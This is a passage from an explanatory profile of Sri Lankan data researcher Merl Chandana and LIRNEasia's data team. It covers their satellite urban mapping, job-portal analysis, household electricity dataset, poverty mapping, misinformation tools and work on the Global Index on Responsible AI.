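# Merl Chandana: career, research and views on AI governance at LIRNEasia

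## Training, first projects and career at LIRNEasia

Merl Chandana is a Sri Lankan data researcher who leads the Data, Algorithms and Policy (DAP) team at LIRNEasia, a Colombo-based policy research organisation that works across Asia and the Pacific. The team applies data science to policy questions and studies how data and AI affect society. Chandana trained as an engineer and worked as an analyst in a government ministry before joining LIRNEasia. Early projects there included work on pandemic technology, job advertisements and the edges of cities. Later work includes a dataset on household electricity use and a regional role in the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which compares what countries do to make AI responsible. Most of the public information about Chandana's career comes from LIRNEasia.

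### LIRNEasia and its big-data practice

LIRNEasia opened in September 2004 with five staff, focusing on the economics of telecom regulation. According to LIRNEasia's *Four Years in Review* (2025), it then expanded into market information for farmers and disaster warnings by mobile phone, and later into the governance of data, algorithms and online platforms. Rohan Samarajiva is its founding chair and was also its chief executive for the first eight years, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rohan Samarajiva*. Helani Galpaya is now chief executive.

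The DAP team grew out of Big Data for Development, a group active since 2012 that Sriganesh Lokanathan co-founded and led. Its best-known data came from mobile networks, and the group used it to study how people move and to inform transport planning. The government invited Lokanathan to contribute to the Western Region Megapolis Plan, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Sriganesh Lokanathan*. By the spring of 2020, Lokanathan had left for a United Nations data lab in Jakarta and the group had its present name. In LIRNEasia's *2019-2020 annual report*, Samarajiva explained that the change was intended to bring data science into all of the organisation's projects, instead of only a few.

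### Education, posts and dates

Chandana holds a bachelor's degree in chemical and process engineering from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka. Chandana worked as an analyst in the Analytics Unit of the Ministry of National Policies and Economic Affairs before joining LIRNEasia. Both facts come from LIRNEasia's staff profile, *Merl Chandana*. No dates for the degree or the ministry job are public.

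Chandana seems to have joined LIRNEasia around the middle of 2019. Chandana's profile was first posted on 2 July 2019, according to LIRNEasia's *Research Team Archives*, though a profile can go up months after someone joins. Chandana's name also appears on a study commissioned in 2019, which is consistent with this timing.

The year Chandana became team lead is not public. The profile filed under July 2019 gives him that title, but LIRNEasia has since rewritten the text, and the longer version covers the electricity data and the Global Index, which came years later. In the annual report written in early 2020, Galpaya named Shazna Zuhyle as the person helping to manage the DAP team. The review of 2020 to 2024 lists Chandana as "Research Manager and Team Lead". He therefore probably became team lead after the spring of 2020 and no later than 2025.

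Chandana was still Research Manager when LIRNEasia's *data Archives* reported a newspaper interview of 28 December 2025, and had been promoted to Senior Research Manager by the time LIRNEasia reported a television interview of 9 August 2026.

### Long-term trends and contact tracing

Chandana's first credited project was a forecasting study. In 2019 the Regional Innovation Centre of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned LIRNEasia to study how the Asia Pacific might change over the following decade. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, Chandana, Lokanathan and Zuhyle wrote the resulting report, *An exploration of megatrends within the Asia-Pacific region*, with contributions from Samarajiva. They objected that most such studies take the perspective of a rich country. They analysed the policy documents of influential governments in the region alongside published forecasts, added statistical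 projections from bodies such as UNDP, and took the synthesis to a group of experts.

This work identified six trends. Growing populations would strain food, water and energy supplies, and the world's economic centre would move to between India and China by 2050. Cities that already held two billion people would gain another 700 million by 2030. Automation would threaten both office and factory jobs, rivalries between states would intensify, and climate change would make all the rest worse.

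Much of this is a digest of other people's projections, and the authors were frank about the holes in it. They had little to say about trade among the countries around the Bay of Bengal, and on internal migration they stuck mainly to India and China. LIRNEasia credits Chandana with a "pivotal role" in the project. The study has four authors and does not divide the work between them. (The staff profile also gives the horizon as 15 years, where the study itself looks to 2030.)

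During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments released phone apps that used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to log which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could warn the contacts of an infected person. Few people installed them. By the end of June 2020, Singapore had begun handing out small wearable tokens that did the same job without a phone. Chandana published a LIRNEasia post about the tokens on 6 July, *Is wearable technology the future of contact tracing?* (2020). On 3 August, Chandana and Bandaranayake published a fuller policy brief, *Key considerations and recommendations for public health officials* (2020), on whether and how other countries should build such devices.

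They reviewed what governments, engineers and epidemiologists had published so far and added figures from LIRNEasia's own AfterAccess survey. It had found that among people aged 15 to 65, only 37% in Sri Lanka, 17% in India and 13% in Pakistan owned a smartphone. The rough consensus at the time was that at least half of a population had to use an app before it made much difference. Even in Singapore, where about 90% of people had smartphones, fewer than 40% had downloaded the country's app.

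The brief gives only those percentages, but an app would have recorded an even smaller share of contacts, because it records a meeting only if both people carry it. If every smartphone owner in Sri Lanka had installed one, and people mixed at random, the app would have recorded 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14% of contacts. For India the figure is about 3%.

A token avoids this problem and also has privacy advantages. Singapore's version had no satellite positioning or internet connection. It kept encrypted records for at most 25 days, and officials could read them only after the owner handed over the device. But the first batch cost about 15 US dollars each, and nobody knew whether people would carry a visible tracking device. Tokens also rely on Bluetooth, which misses some real contacts and records some false ones, so they widen coverage but don't make individual readings more reliable.

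Chandana and Bandaranayake recommended cautious trials, with an expert working group, a gradual and constantly monitored rollout that began with the most vulnerable, voluntary use by default, public consultation, and an independent oversight body. The evidence in mid-2020 could hardly have supported a stronger recommendation, because the only large deployment, Singapore's, was weeks old.

### Machine learning and the case of Homagama

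The other early projects use machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. To train a program to find buildings in a satellite image, a person labels some patches of ground as "building" and others as "not building", and the program searches for the combination of colours and brightness that best separates the two. The finished program, called a model, can then label new patches. Because a model may memorise its examples, its makers leave some labelled patches out of training and count how many of them the model labels correctly.

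Chandana's first publication on the subject, *The state of the art in leveraging public domain remote sensing data* (2020), surveyed the free sources of satellite imagery, the techniques for analysing them, and the obstacles to using them in development work. Less than two years later, the team had its own map.

The map started from an oddity in how Sri Lanka classifies urban areas. Homagama, a densely built town in the Colombo District, is about ten kilometres from one of the country's most crowded cities but is officially rural. Sri Lanka counts a place as urban only if a Municipal Council or an Urban Council runs it, and Homagama has a Pradeshiya Sabha, the type of local council that runs everywhere else. By this rule about 18.2% of Sri Lankans live in urban areas, and UN-Habitat's *Is Sri Lanka one of the least urbanised countries on earth* ranks the country fifth from the bottom among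 233. In 1987 the government abolished a third kind of urban body, the Town Council, and part of the urban population immediately became rural in the statistics. The classification affects how much money a place gets for services and how the state responds to disasters there.

LIRNEasia's *Towards a Better Understanding of Sri Lankan Cities Using Satellite Imagery* (2022) sets out a different measure, based on what is on the ground regardless of the local council. Chandana wrote the post, but it uses "we" throughout to describe the mapping, so the credit belongs to the team.

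1. The team collects examples. It looks at places in Google's map imagery, which is sharp enough to show single houses, and marks each as built-up or not.
2. It takes free images of the same places from the European Space Agency's Sentinel satellites for the year 2020 and throws out the bad ones. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. To the computer a pixel is a short list of numbers, such as how strongly that patch of ground reflects different kinds of light.
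3. It trains a random forest on the marked examples. This is a large collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers ("is this value above that threshold?"). Every tree learns from a different random portion of the examples, and the forest's answer is the majority vote.
4. The forest labels every pixel in the Colombo District, which yields a map with built-up land in white and everything else in black.
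5. The team checks the map against examples it had kept apart. The model was right nearly 90% of the time.

This map alone can't show whether Homagama is urban, because a farmhouse is built-up and a city park is not. A definition of "urban" has to consider the surrounding area too. A square kilometre holds 10,000 of these pixels. If, for example, the map showed 6,000 of them in white, the density would be 60%, and a rule that calls anything above 50% urban would class the square as urban whichever council runs it. In January 2022 the team had not yet done this. It planned to adopt a UN-Habitat definition based on building density, to cover the whole country, and to trace change over five decades with older, coarser images from the Landsat satellites. The post gives no density for Homagama.

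How far a map with 90% accuracy can be trusted depends on the place. Suppose the model mislabels one pixel in ten, whether or not the land is built-up. Where 60% of the land is built-up, the map will show 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), which is close. In a village where the true share is 5%, it will show about 14%, nearly three times the true figure. The map is therefore fairly reliable for a dense town like Homagama, but less so for the thinly built fringe, where cities grow. The same error rate also shrinks measured growth by a fifth, so a rise of ten percentage points on the ground appears as eight on the map.

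Other errors are harder to measure. Bare soil can look like concrete in satellite images, and trees can hide small houses. The team began with Colombo because it knew the district well enough to judge the map by eye. This was sensible for a first test, but a model trained on Colombo may do worse in the drier, less populated parts of the island.

The LIRNEasia map relies on satellite images, which show roofs and roads but not people, so an industrial estate where nobody lives will be classed as just as urban as a crowded suburb. The rival definitions cited in the post's notes count inhabitants. Bilesha Weeraratne of Sri Lanka's Institute of Policy Studies combined population size and density with how many households depend on firewood and well water, and got an urban share of 43.8%. An index based on population and travel time to a sizeable settlement gives 47%. The LIRNEasia map cannot produce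 such a figure without census data, but it costs little and the team can redraw it every year, whereas censuses are infrequent. It therefore seems better suited to tracking where a city spreads than to deciding how many people need a clinic.

LIRNEasia describes this as the first comprehensive attempt to map the country's urban areas in such fine detail, and Chandana's profile still lists urban expansion among current projects. The technique is now somewhat dated. *Mapping Africa settlements* (2024) classes random forests as "shallow" models, as distinct from deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Kakooei, Bailie and Pettersson (2026) used deep learning to map the whole continent in *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa*.

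### Skills and job advertisements

Governments usually learn what skills employers want through surveys, which are slow and expensive. In 2019 LIRNEasia began work on a quicker source, the advertisements on Sri Lankan job boards. The team built a program that scans the boards and uses natural language processing to extract the required skills from each job description. Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work, which Chandana's profile mentions among past projects. LIRNEasia's *Future of Work* describes the method and aim but reports no findings about which skills were in demand.

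The tool led to a larger commission. In February 2022, LIRNEasia's *Exploring the use of online job portals for labour market analysis* (2022) announced a grant from the Asian Development Bank to study whether job portals could serve the same purpose in 12 Asian and Pacific economies, from Bhutan and Fiji to India and Singapore. As a first step, Chandana and Jayawickrama (2022) reviewed earlier research in *Use of online job portal data in research and in practice*. The main results appeared in the Asian Development Bank's *Leveraging Online Job Portal Data in Asia and the Pacific* (2024). Chandana is listed first among the four people who prepared it. Galpaya is one of the eight members of the LIRNEasia research team, and this is the only project described here that names them both. The acknowledgements do not list individual contributions.

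The researchers examined 34 portals, looking at five to ten advertisements on each, and interviewed seven portal operators and researchers. They had to register to see what portals ask of jobseekers, and they created fictitious profiles to avoid using their own details. Where a portal's terms forbade this, they wrote to ask first. Three portals raised no objection, and the team left out those that never answered, which left ten portals.

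They found a good deal of data in formats that were hard to analyse. All 34 portals accepted advertisements as text, but seven also took images, often scans of newspaper notices, which a computer must convert to text before it can analyse them. Only six portals had largely standardised their entries, and fourteen left most of the important information in free-form descriptions. Almost every portal had a separate field for the job title, but only seven had one for skills, which a skills ministry would want to count. This partly justifies the earlier tool, since on most portals a program has to extract the skills from free-form text.

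A more serious problem is that the data leave out many jobs and people. Portals carry far more office jobs than manual ones, and some vacancies never go online. Some advertisements appear twice, and others match no real opening. Women, who on average have less time and weaker digital skills, are more likely to leave profiles incomplete and so be left out of an analysis. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot in each country, and drawing conclusions about the whole labour market only alongside a proper survey of vacancies. Its own counts describe how the websites are built, but include too few advertisements per portal to show which jobs were growing.

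The grant also covered a test on real data from the Sri Lankan portal TopJobs. The team was to convert advertisements posted as images into text, then look for the effect of a major shock on hiring. LIRNEasia's *Use of online job portal data in research and in practice* (January 2024) reported that the team had tested and refined its methods on vacancies from a Sri Lankan portal. The bank's report covers only the survey of portals, and LIRNEasia's summary gives no figures for the shock's effect on jobs.

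## Datasets and AI tools built since 2023

The satellite maps and job-market studies used existing data. For its next large project, the DAP team had to collect its own because Sri Lanka had no detailed public data on how individual households use electricity. The team has also mapped poverty and built tools to counter misinformation, though it has published much less about the tools.

### The household electricity dataset

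The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets on problems in low- and middle-income countries, financed the project, and LIRNEasia was looking for a survey firm by July 2023. LIRNEasia's *Household electricity consumption dataset (LACUNA)* describes a plan to interview 4,000 customers of the Lanka Electricity Company (LECO) in three rounds over a year and collect 20 months of consumption records. Half of the homes would have smart meters, which log consumption every 15 minutes, and the rest would have ordinary meters, which give one figure a month.

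*Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished dataset of 4,063 homes. It credits Chandana as the main author, who supervised all aspects of the dataset's development. Chanuka Algama prepared the consumption data, Dinithi Dissanayake developed the questionnaire, Isuruni Fernando oversaw the survey, and Nipuni Habaragamuwa led the cleaning of the answers. Kasun Amarasinghe, also at Carnegie Mellon University, provided overall supervision.

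To join the two kinds of data, LIRNEasia drew customers at random from LECO's database, and interviewers visited their homes. The interviewers told each household that the team would link its answers to its meter readings, and asked for consent. The team then replaced names and addresses with a household ID that appears in both sets of files.

A smart meter records a running total, so anyone using the data has to subtract each reading from the next. If a meter shows 4,210.0 kilowatt-hours at 7 pm and 4,210.5 at 7:15, the home used half a kilowatt-hour in 15 minutes, an average of 2 kilowatts. The readings alone can't show whether this was an air conditioner in one bedroom or an iron and a rice cooker in a house of eight people. The survey lists the people and appliances in each home, and how many hours each fan, bulb and air conditioner ran in the past week. But those hours come from memory,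 and the answers don't show how much electricity the home used. With both the readings and the survey, researchers can study how much air conditioning adds to the evening peak, or which kinds of household could move their consumption to cheaper hours.

Algama and colleagues obtained 21.97 million smart-meter readings, or 20.2% of a possible 108.8 million. That maximum works out as a reading every 15 minutes from 1,431 homes for 792 days. At the same rate, 2,000 homes could have produced a similar total, about 117 million, over 20 months (about 608 days). Part of the shortfall arises because the 15-minute files begin only in October 2023. Counting from then, the data are 35.5% complete, and the remaining gaps come from communication failures, power cuts and server faults. The average smart-metered home has the equivalent of 160 days of readings.

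LECO also stores a reading from the same meters every six hours, and 47.7% of those are available. Every home has all 25 monthly figures for the period they cover, so these are safer for comparing households over time. The 15-minute data can show daily routines in the homes and weeks with good coverage.

The article also reports more than 50 million meter readings. The file sizes in LIRNEasia's *Ongoing and Completed Analysis of Sri Lankan Residential Electricity Consumption* add up to about 50.1 million smart-meter readings, but these include readings from homes the team never surveyed. Only about 24 million readings of all kinds come from surveyed homes.

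The sample also has gaps. The team interviewed 1,788 households with smart meters before running out of eligible ones. LECO failed to keep the readings for 350 of them, which left 1,438. About 65% of the smart-metered households interviewed were in one branch area, Moratuwa. LECO serves only part of the western and south-western coast, so the results don't apply to the whole country.

Fieldwork also stopped from the end of January to July 2024, after LECO raised concerns, which the article doesn't specify. To finish on time, the team ran the later rounds close together, some only three or four weeks apart. That left families little time to replace a refrigerator or change their habits between interviews. Still, nearly 84% of the households stayed in the survey to the end.

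Even with these gaps, the dataset is unusually large. A comparable one from Pakistan covers 42 homes, and a British one that combines detailed metering with surveys covers 255. Both include measurements that the Sri Lankan data lack. The Pakistani dataset, for example, records the consumption of individual high-powered devices.

The article warns in its main text that someone might still identify a household by combining the dataset with other sources, but says in an appendix that this is impossible. The warning is more credible, because the files describe each home's rooms, appliances and occupants in detail and name the administrative area it is in. The team had not carried out a comprehensive data protection assessment.

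By the time of the article, people had downloaded the dataset more than 200 times, but its authors knew of no peer-reviewed study that used it.

### Do inefficient appliances cost poorer households more?

Chandana described an early finding from the project at a LIRNEasia forum in December 2024. Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka's future* (2024) reported that poorer households spent more because they relied on inefficient appliances, but it doesn't explain what "more" means. Samarajiva had proposed much the same idea at the forum as a hypothesis.

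If the claim means more rupees in total, it seems unlikely to hold in general, because richer homes tend to be larger and have more appliances. The dataset could settle this, since it includes each household's monthly consumption and socio-economic class, but the 2026 article doesn't report the comparison.

It could also mean a larger share of income. The dataset has no precise incomes, so a researcher would have to compare bills with what families said they spent in the previous month. But a larger share would not show that appliances were the cause. Two families with identical appliances might each pay 3,000 rupees a month for electricity. If one earns 60,000 rupees and the other 300,000, the bill is 5% of the first family's income and 1% of the second's.

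Samarajiva's hypothesis is best read as saying that poorer families pay more for the same service, such as an evening's light or a cold refrigerator. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about as much light as a 9-watt LED but costs more than six times as much to run. The survey recorded the type, wattage and hours of use of light bulbs, so a researcher could estimate how much families pay for the same amount of light.

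Refrigerators probably matter more. The Sri Lanka Sustainable Energy Authority estimated in 2010 that a refrigerator accounts for 52% of a typical home's electricity. At that share, a replacement that used a third less would cut the home's consumption by about 17%. The survey asked how old and how large families' refrigerators were and whether they had been bought second-hand. But the meters measure whole homes, so researchers can only estimate how much electricity an old refrigerator uses.

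The data could therefore support a partial test of the claim, but the team has not published one, so the finding is best treated as preliminary. The third round of interviews was still under way when Chandana spoke, and in 2026 the authors described a machine learning study of inefficient households as ongoing.

Other evidence shows that poor households have trouble paying for electricity, but not that their appliances are the reason. CSF's *Electricity Research Brief March 2025* (2025) found low-income households with arrears as high as 70,000 to 100,000 rupees. It also records average tariff increases of 75% in August 2022 and 66% in February 2023, which could push families into debt regardless of which refrigerator they own.

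### Mapping poverty with phone records and satellites

As in its work on job advertisements, the team looked for a quicker substitute for surveys, this time to measure poverty. In *Using mobile call detail records (CDRs) and remote sensing data*, Algama and Chandana (2023) tested whether data that phone networks and satellites already collect could show where poor people live. They extended this work with Viren Dias and Amarasinghe in *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a workshop at AAAI-25, a large AI conference. Algama is the first author of both papers and presented the second, according to LIRNEasia (2025).

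The phone data are 2013 call detail records from two of Sri Lanka's leading mobile operators. According to the World Bank's *Poverty Mapping*, such a record typically contains an encrypted user ID, the cell tower, the time and the type of event, such as a call or a text. The team used the records to calculate how much people in each area called, how far they travelled, how many calls they made per contact and what kind of phone they had. It added geographic data such as night-time lights, rainfall, population density and distance to roads. The 2025 paper also used satellite images, which a neural network condensed into 128 numbers for each area.

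The areas are Grama Niladhari (GN) divisions, the smallest administrative units in the country. No public poverty figures existed at that level, so the team built an index from the 2012 census to judge its results against. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of variables that best captures the differences between places. The team assumes that this mix reflects poverty, and calls the result only "moderately accurate".

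In the 2023 draft, the team first tried an unsupervised method, which did not use the census index to produce its ranking. They applied principal component analysis to the phone and geographic data, then checked whether the resulting ranking matched the census. The method found 45% of the poorest quarter of GN divisions with geographic data alone, 6.1% with phone records alone, and 3.3% with both.

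Algama and Chandana concluded that the phone-based versions performed very poorly. But picking divisions at random would have found about 25%, so a result of 3.3% suggests that the ranking may have been reversed. Principal component analysis can return a scale in either direction, and a score that rises with phone use will probably put richer places at the top. The draft's figures for the poorest half fit this explanation, since the phone-only ranking found 30% of them and the combined ranking 26%. If reversed, the rankings would have found 70% and 74%, about as good as the 71% from geographic data alone. The phone records may therefore have been more informative than the draft suggests.

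The team then turned to supervised methods, in which the program learns from the census index. One model in the 2023 draft explained 78% of the variation in the index using phone records, while two others explained 46%. According to the formula in the 2025 paper, the better model also uses the poverty of neighbouring areas to predict each area's own. This makes the result less useful than it looks, because the poverty of neighbouring areas is also unknown between censuses.

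XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, gave the best results in the 2025 paper. The table gives its nationwide results. R² is the share of the variation in the index that the model explains, and the other columns show how many of the poorest places it found. Divisional secretariat (DS) divisions are the next level up from GN divisions.

| Data used | R² | Poorest 25 DS divisions | Poorest 100 GN divisions | Poorest 500 GN divisions |
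|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and geographic | 0.81 | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Phone only | 0.70 | 77% | 56% | 71% |
| Geographic only | 0.82 | 76% | 73% | 68% |

The paper's main result is that the model found 22 of the 25 poorest DS divisions (88%). The columns for the poorest places matter more than R², because an aid agency with money for 200 villages needs to pick the poorest ones and has little use for exact scores. When tested on finding the 200 poorest GN divisions, the models found more than twice as many as a simple ranking by night-time lights.

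The figures from Algama and colleagues are more mixed than their claim that combining the data sources consistently gave better results. Geographic data alone did slightly better than the combined data on the 100 poorest GN divisions. In rural areas, a random forest using geographic data found 68% of the poorest 25 DS divisions, compared with 44% when the team added phone records. Phone records helped more in towns.

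It is uncertain how well the models would work in a new year. The team took care to keep neighbouring areas from appearing in both the training and test data, and repeated its random split 1,000 times. But it had no poverty data from a second date, and the team says it "intentionally overfitted" the models to the census, on the assumption that the link between poverty and the other data stays stable. That assumption is doubtful for phone records, because many people have moved from ordinary calls to messaging apps since 2013, so a fall in calls no longer means what it did then. The maps also predate the economic crisis of 2022, so they can't guide aid today.

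Phone records also raise privacy problems. Encrypting the user ID hides the number, but the towers a phone uses at night and during the day can reveal where its owner lives and works. The published maps show only whole divisions, so the main risk is in handling the raw records. The paper describes the privacy and legal work as prohibitive for other researchers who want to repeat the method, and suggests starting with satellite data instead.

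Another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that people without phones leave no call records. They are likely to be among the poorest, so measures such as calls per contact describe only their better-off neighbours. Training on the census corrects some of this, because the census counts everyone and the model can learn that few calls in a populous area are a sign of poverty. This correction may fail where people have few phones for other reasons, such as poor coverage or old age. The maps also miss poor families in prosperous areas, because they rank whole areas.

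### Ambulances and early learning

Two other projects are much less well documented. According to LIRNEasia, Chandana is studying how data and AI could improve Sri Lanka's emergency ambulance services, and aims to develop equitable, safe and accountable tools. The staff profile gives no data source, method or result, so it isn't clear whether the team has built anything.

Chandana has written an article for LIRNEasia about the reading and arithmetic skills that children should have by the end of Grade 3. It cites a World Bank estimate that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a short passage, and places Sri Lanka in the same pattern. The article describes the problem but isn't evidence of a working tool. LIRNEasia reports that other members of the team work on related subjects. Amanda Ariyaratne studies how students behave in online learning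 systems to design software that recommends lessons, and Ranushi Ediritillekege works on a system to help hospital doctors diagnose children.

### Misinformation and local-language tools

The team's work on misinformation relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read, write and answer questions. These models tend to do worse in languages with less training text, such as Sinhala. Chandana's profile lists research on whether AI can help human fact-checkers, and in July 2025 Chandana moderated a Colombo panel on using AI against misinformation, according to LIRNEasia's *ethical ai Archives*. LIRNEasia's *Can AI assist in solving the very problems it creates?* (2025) lists more investment in local-language tools among the panel's priorities.

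LIRNEasia has also run a nationally representative survey of Sinhala and Tamil news consumers. Its *From Evidence to Action* (2025) describes the survey and an experiment on ways to counter misinformation. This research informed a workshop in November 2025.

Most public information about the tools comes from *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026), LIRNEasia's account of a closed meeting in Colombo on 3 November 2026. Galpaya told the meeting that LIRNEasia had built and published collections of Sinhala and Bengali text and developed an AI tool to support Sri Lankan fact-checkers. The collections include local news and colloquial language, which matters because a model trained only on formal writing may misread social media posts. Ameresekere gives no figures for the size of the collections or the accuracy of the tool.

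LIRNEasia researchers also presented models for spotting viral misinformation on Twitter in Sri Lanka. Madhushan Ramalingam works on this study, which The Asia Foundation funds. The research suggested that short posts that came from smaller accounts and put less emphasis on sources tended to go viral. One possible use is to warn people when a post repeats a claim that fact-checkers have debunked.

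The result about small accounts is hard to interpret without the sample sizes. Suppose small accounts publish 9,000 misleading posts and large ones publish 1,000, and that 1% of the first group and 5% of the second go viral. Small accounts would then produce 90 viral posts and large ones 50, even though each post from a large account was five times as likely to go viral. Before deciding which accounts to watch, a platform would need to know whether the study measured the number of viral posts or the likelihood of a post going viral.

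Another project, with a partner that Ameresekere doesn't name, aims to improve ethical standards in news reporting. A program collects articles every day, and LLMs rank them by their risk of containing unethical reporting, so that human reviewers can start with the worst. Ramalingam also leads work on an "ethical spell checker" for journalists, which may be part of the same effort. Reviewers may never read serious cases that the model ranks low, and there are no published figures on how often this happens.

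The researchers also compared two ways of checking facts with an LLM. In a fixed pipeline, programmers set the steps in advance, such as picking out the claim, searching for evidence, comparing the two and giving a verdict. In the agent-based version, the LLM decides what to search for, which leads to follow and when to stop. An agent can pursue an unexpected lead, but its costs are harder to predict and its errors harder to trace. Ameresekere doesn't say which did better. A separate pilot study, also without published results, looked at how people perceive fact-checks labelled "AI-generated".

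More detailed findings on how newspapers covered Cyclone Ditwah in 2025 were presented at the meeting. Ediritillekege contributes to this research, which uses language-processing software to compare the tone, stance and framing of articles as media ownership becomes more concentrated. State-owned papers were more favourable to the government, but the researchers found other differences hard to explain. Sinhala and English coverage differed even under the same owner. The researchers did not analyse Tamil newspapers, a serious omission because Tamil is an official language of Sri Lanka.

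The public evening event on 3 November was about building AI for local languages. Romesh Ranawana, who chairs an AI advisory committee at GovTech, reviewed Sri Lanka's existing models and datasets and stressed the need for better data. Shashank Bharadwaj of the Indian company Sarvam AI and William Tjhi of AI Singapore then described how their organisations build models for Indian and Southeast Asian languages, and a panel discussion followed. Chandana was not among the evening's opening, keynote or presentation speakers. Ameresekere doesn't name the LIRNEasia researchers who presented at the closed meeting, so it isn't clear whether Chandana spoke that day.

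## Measuring how Asian governments handle AI

Besides building its own datasets, LIRNEasia has helped collect evidence on what governments do about AI. Most of this work is for the Global Index on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. Responsible AI means designing, using and governing AI in ways that respect human rights and ethical principles. Chandana had a leading role in the Asian part of the first edition, published in 2024, and co-wrote a report on the region's results. A second edition came out in July 2026.

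### The first edition

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) compares 138 countries using evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. It divides responsible AI into 19 themes in three dimensions. The human rights dimension includes gender equality and children's rights. The governance dimension includes national AI policy, impact assessments and rules for buying AI with public money. The capacities dimension includes training for civil servants and international cooperation.

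A researcher in each country answered 98 questions on each theme, 1,862 in all. The questions covered government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions (steps to carry out a framework, or projects that go ahead without one) and the work of non-state actors such as universities, civil society groups and companies. A country's scores for frameworks and actions could differ. Japan and Slovenia had similar overall scores, but Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia did the reverse.

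The index scored each of these three pillars out of 100 by averaging the results across themes. It then multiplied the scores by coefficients based on World Bank and Freedom House ratings of such things as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. The coefficients were meant to reflect how effective a framework or campaign could be in each country. If two countries had identical AI laws worth 40 points, but coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, they would end up with 36 and 20 points. The overall score was a weighted sum of the adjusted pillar scores, but the 2024 report doesn't give the weights.

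About two-thirds of countries scored 25 or less. The average for Asia and Oceania was 19.80, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 31st in AI responsibility index*, and the Philippines scored 35.46. The Philippine examples that Adams and colleagues highlighted included a bill that would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable. The first edition counted draft laws as government actions, so a country could gain credit for a bill that never passed.

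LIRNEasia was one of two Asian hubs for this edition, and one of 16 worldwide according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the hub supervised researchers in 15 countries, checked their questionnaires against guidelines, and approved or rejected them. Approved questionnaires went to a separate group of reviewers, and LIRNEasia helped the researchers respond to comments. The hub therefore had real influence over the quality of the data but did not have the final say.

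LIRNEasia credits Chandana with leading the regional team. Adams and colleagues thank him, along with Galpaya and Nipuni Habaragamuwa, but don't describe what each of them did.

### The 2025 report on Asia

The regional report has appeared as a summary and a draft. LIRNEasia announced the summary in *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025) on 18 March 2025 and planned to release the full report in April. Two days later it opened the draft for public comment until 13 April.

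Chandana and Sukitha Bandaranayake are the report's main authors. The first part covers Asia's standing in the index and patterns within the region. The second consists of national case studies, which they wrote with Ana Florido, who co-wrote the global report. Anushka Jain and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian organisation, wrote the case study on India. The last part covers developments likely to shape AI governance in Asia. The two announcements don't include the findings, the recommendations or the names of the other countries studied.

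The case studies could add a good deal to the scores, because they can show how the ministry responsible for a policy applies it. The forward-looking part was also useful, since the index's evidence was already 16 months old. But the report isn't an independent check on the index, because Chandana had supervised some of the data collection and the global report lists Jain among its contributors.

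### The second edition

The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The average score is about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South (roughly, developing countries). A case is one policy area in one country, so a government with frameworks in ten areas counts ten times.

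Much of the growth in the Global South was in soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and principles that are not legally binding. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* puts the non-binding share at 78% there, compared with 42% in the Global North. It also reports that the average number of topics a country's frameworks cover rose by 88% in the South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35% in the North, from 8.2 to 11.1. Although the percentage increase was larger in the South, the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

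The EU AI Act explains part of the difference, because the index lets a binding international framework count as a national one and so gives every member state credit for the act. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Adams and colleagues, the foundation president Vilas Dhar attributes about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition to the act.

The report's two forewords explain the Global South's weaker results with different emphases. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme lists weak bargaining power in the global AI industry alongside shortages of money, infrastructure and technical skill. Those shortages largely concern state capacity, a government's ability to carry out and enforce its policies. Dhar attributes the scarcity of binding rules mainly to weak bargaining power and rejects a lack of capacity as the explanation, arguing that poorer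 countries have to regulate technology they depend on and can't yet replace.

Bargaining power might explain why a government hesitates to bind a foreign AI company, but it probably doesn't explain why the same government fails to train its own civil servants. The index can't separate bargaining power from other causes, because it records whether something happened and not why.

Japan came first in Asia with 55.66, followed by the Kyrgyz Republic (51.64), South Korea (47.69), Singapore (45.21) and China (43.58). The index measures how countries govern AI, not the strength of their AI industries. These scores do not show that Asia has improved since 2024. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, the methodology for the new edition, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing overall scores between editions because the scoring changed so much. They compare only matching evidence,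 such as whether a country had any framework on children's rights in both editions.

LIRNEasia's hub grew to 21 countries. LIRNEasia's *Chanduni Bandara* lists Bandara, a junior researcher who joined in February 2025, as both the hub's regional supervisor and its country researcher for Sri Lanka. Regional supervisors or country coordinators normally do the first review of a questionnaire, so someone else would have had to review hers for that step to be independent. The methodology also provides for later checks by global reviewers and a central data team.

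Chandana may have had a role in the second edition as head of the DAP team, but there is no public evidence of what it was. The 2026 report thanks Bandara but doesn't list Chandana among its contributors.

### How the new score works

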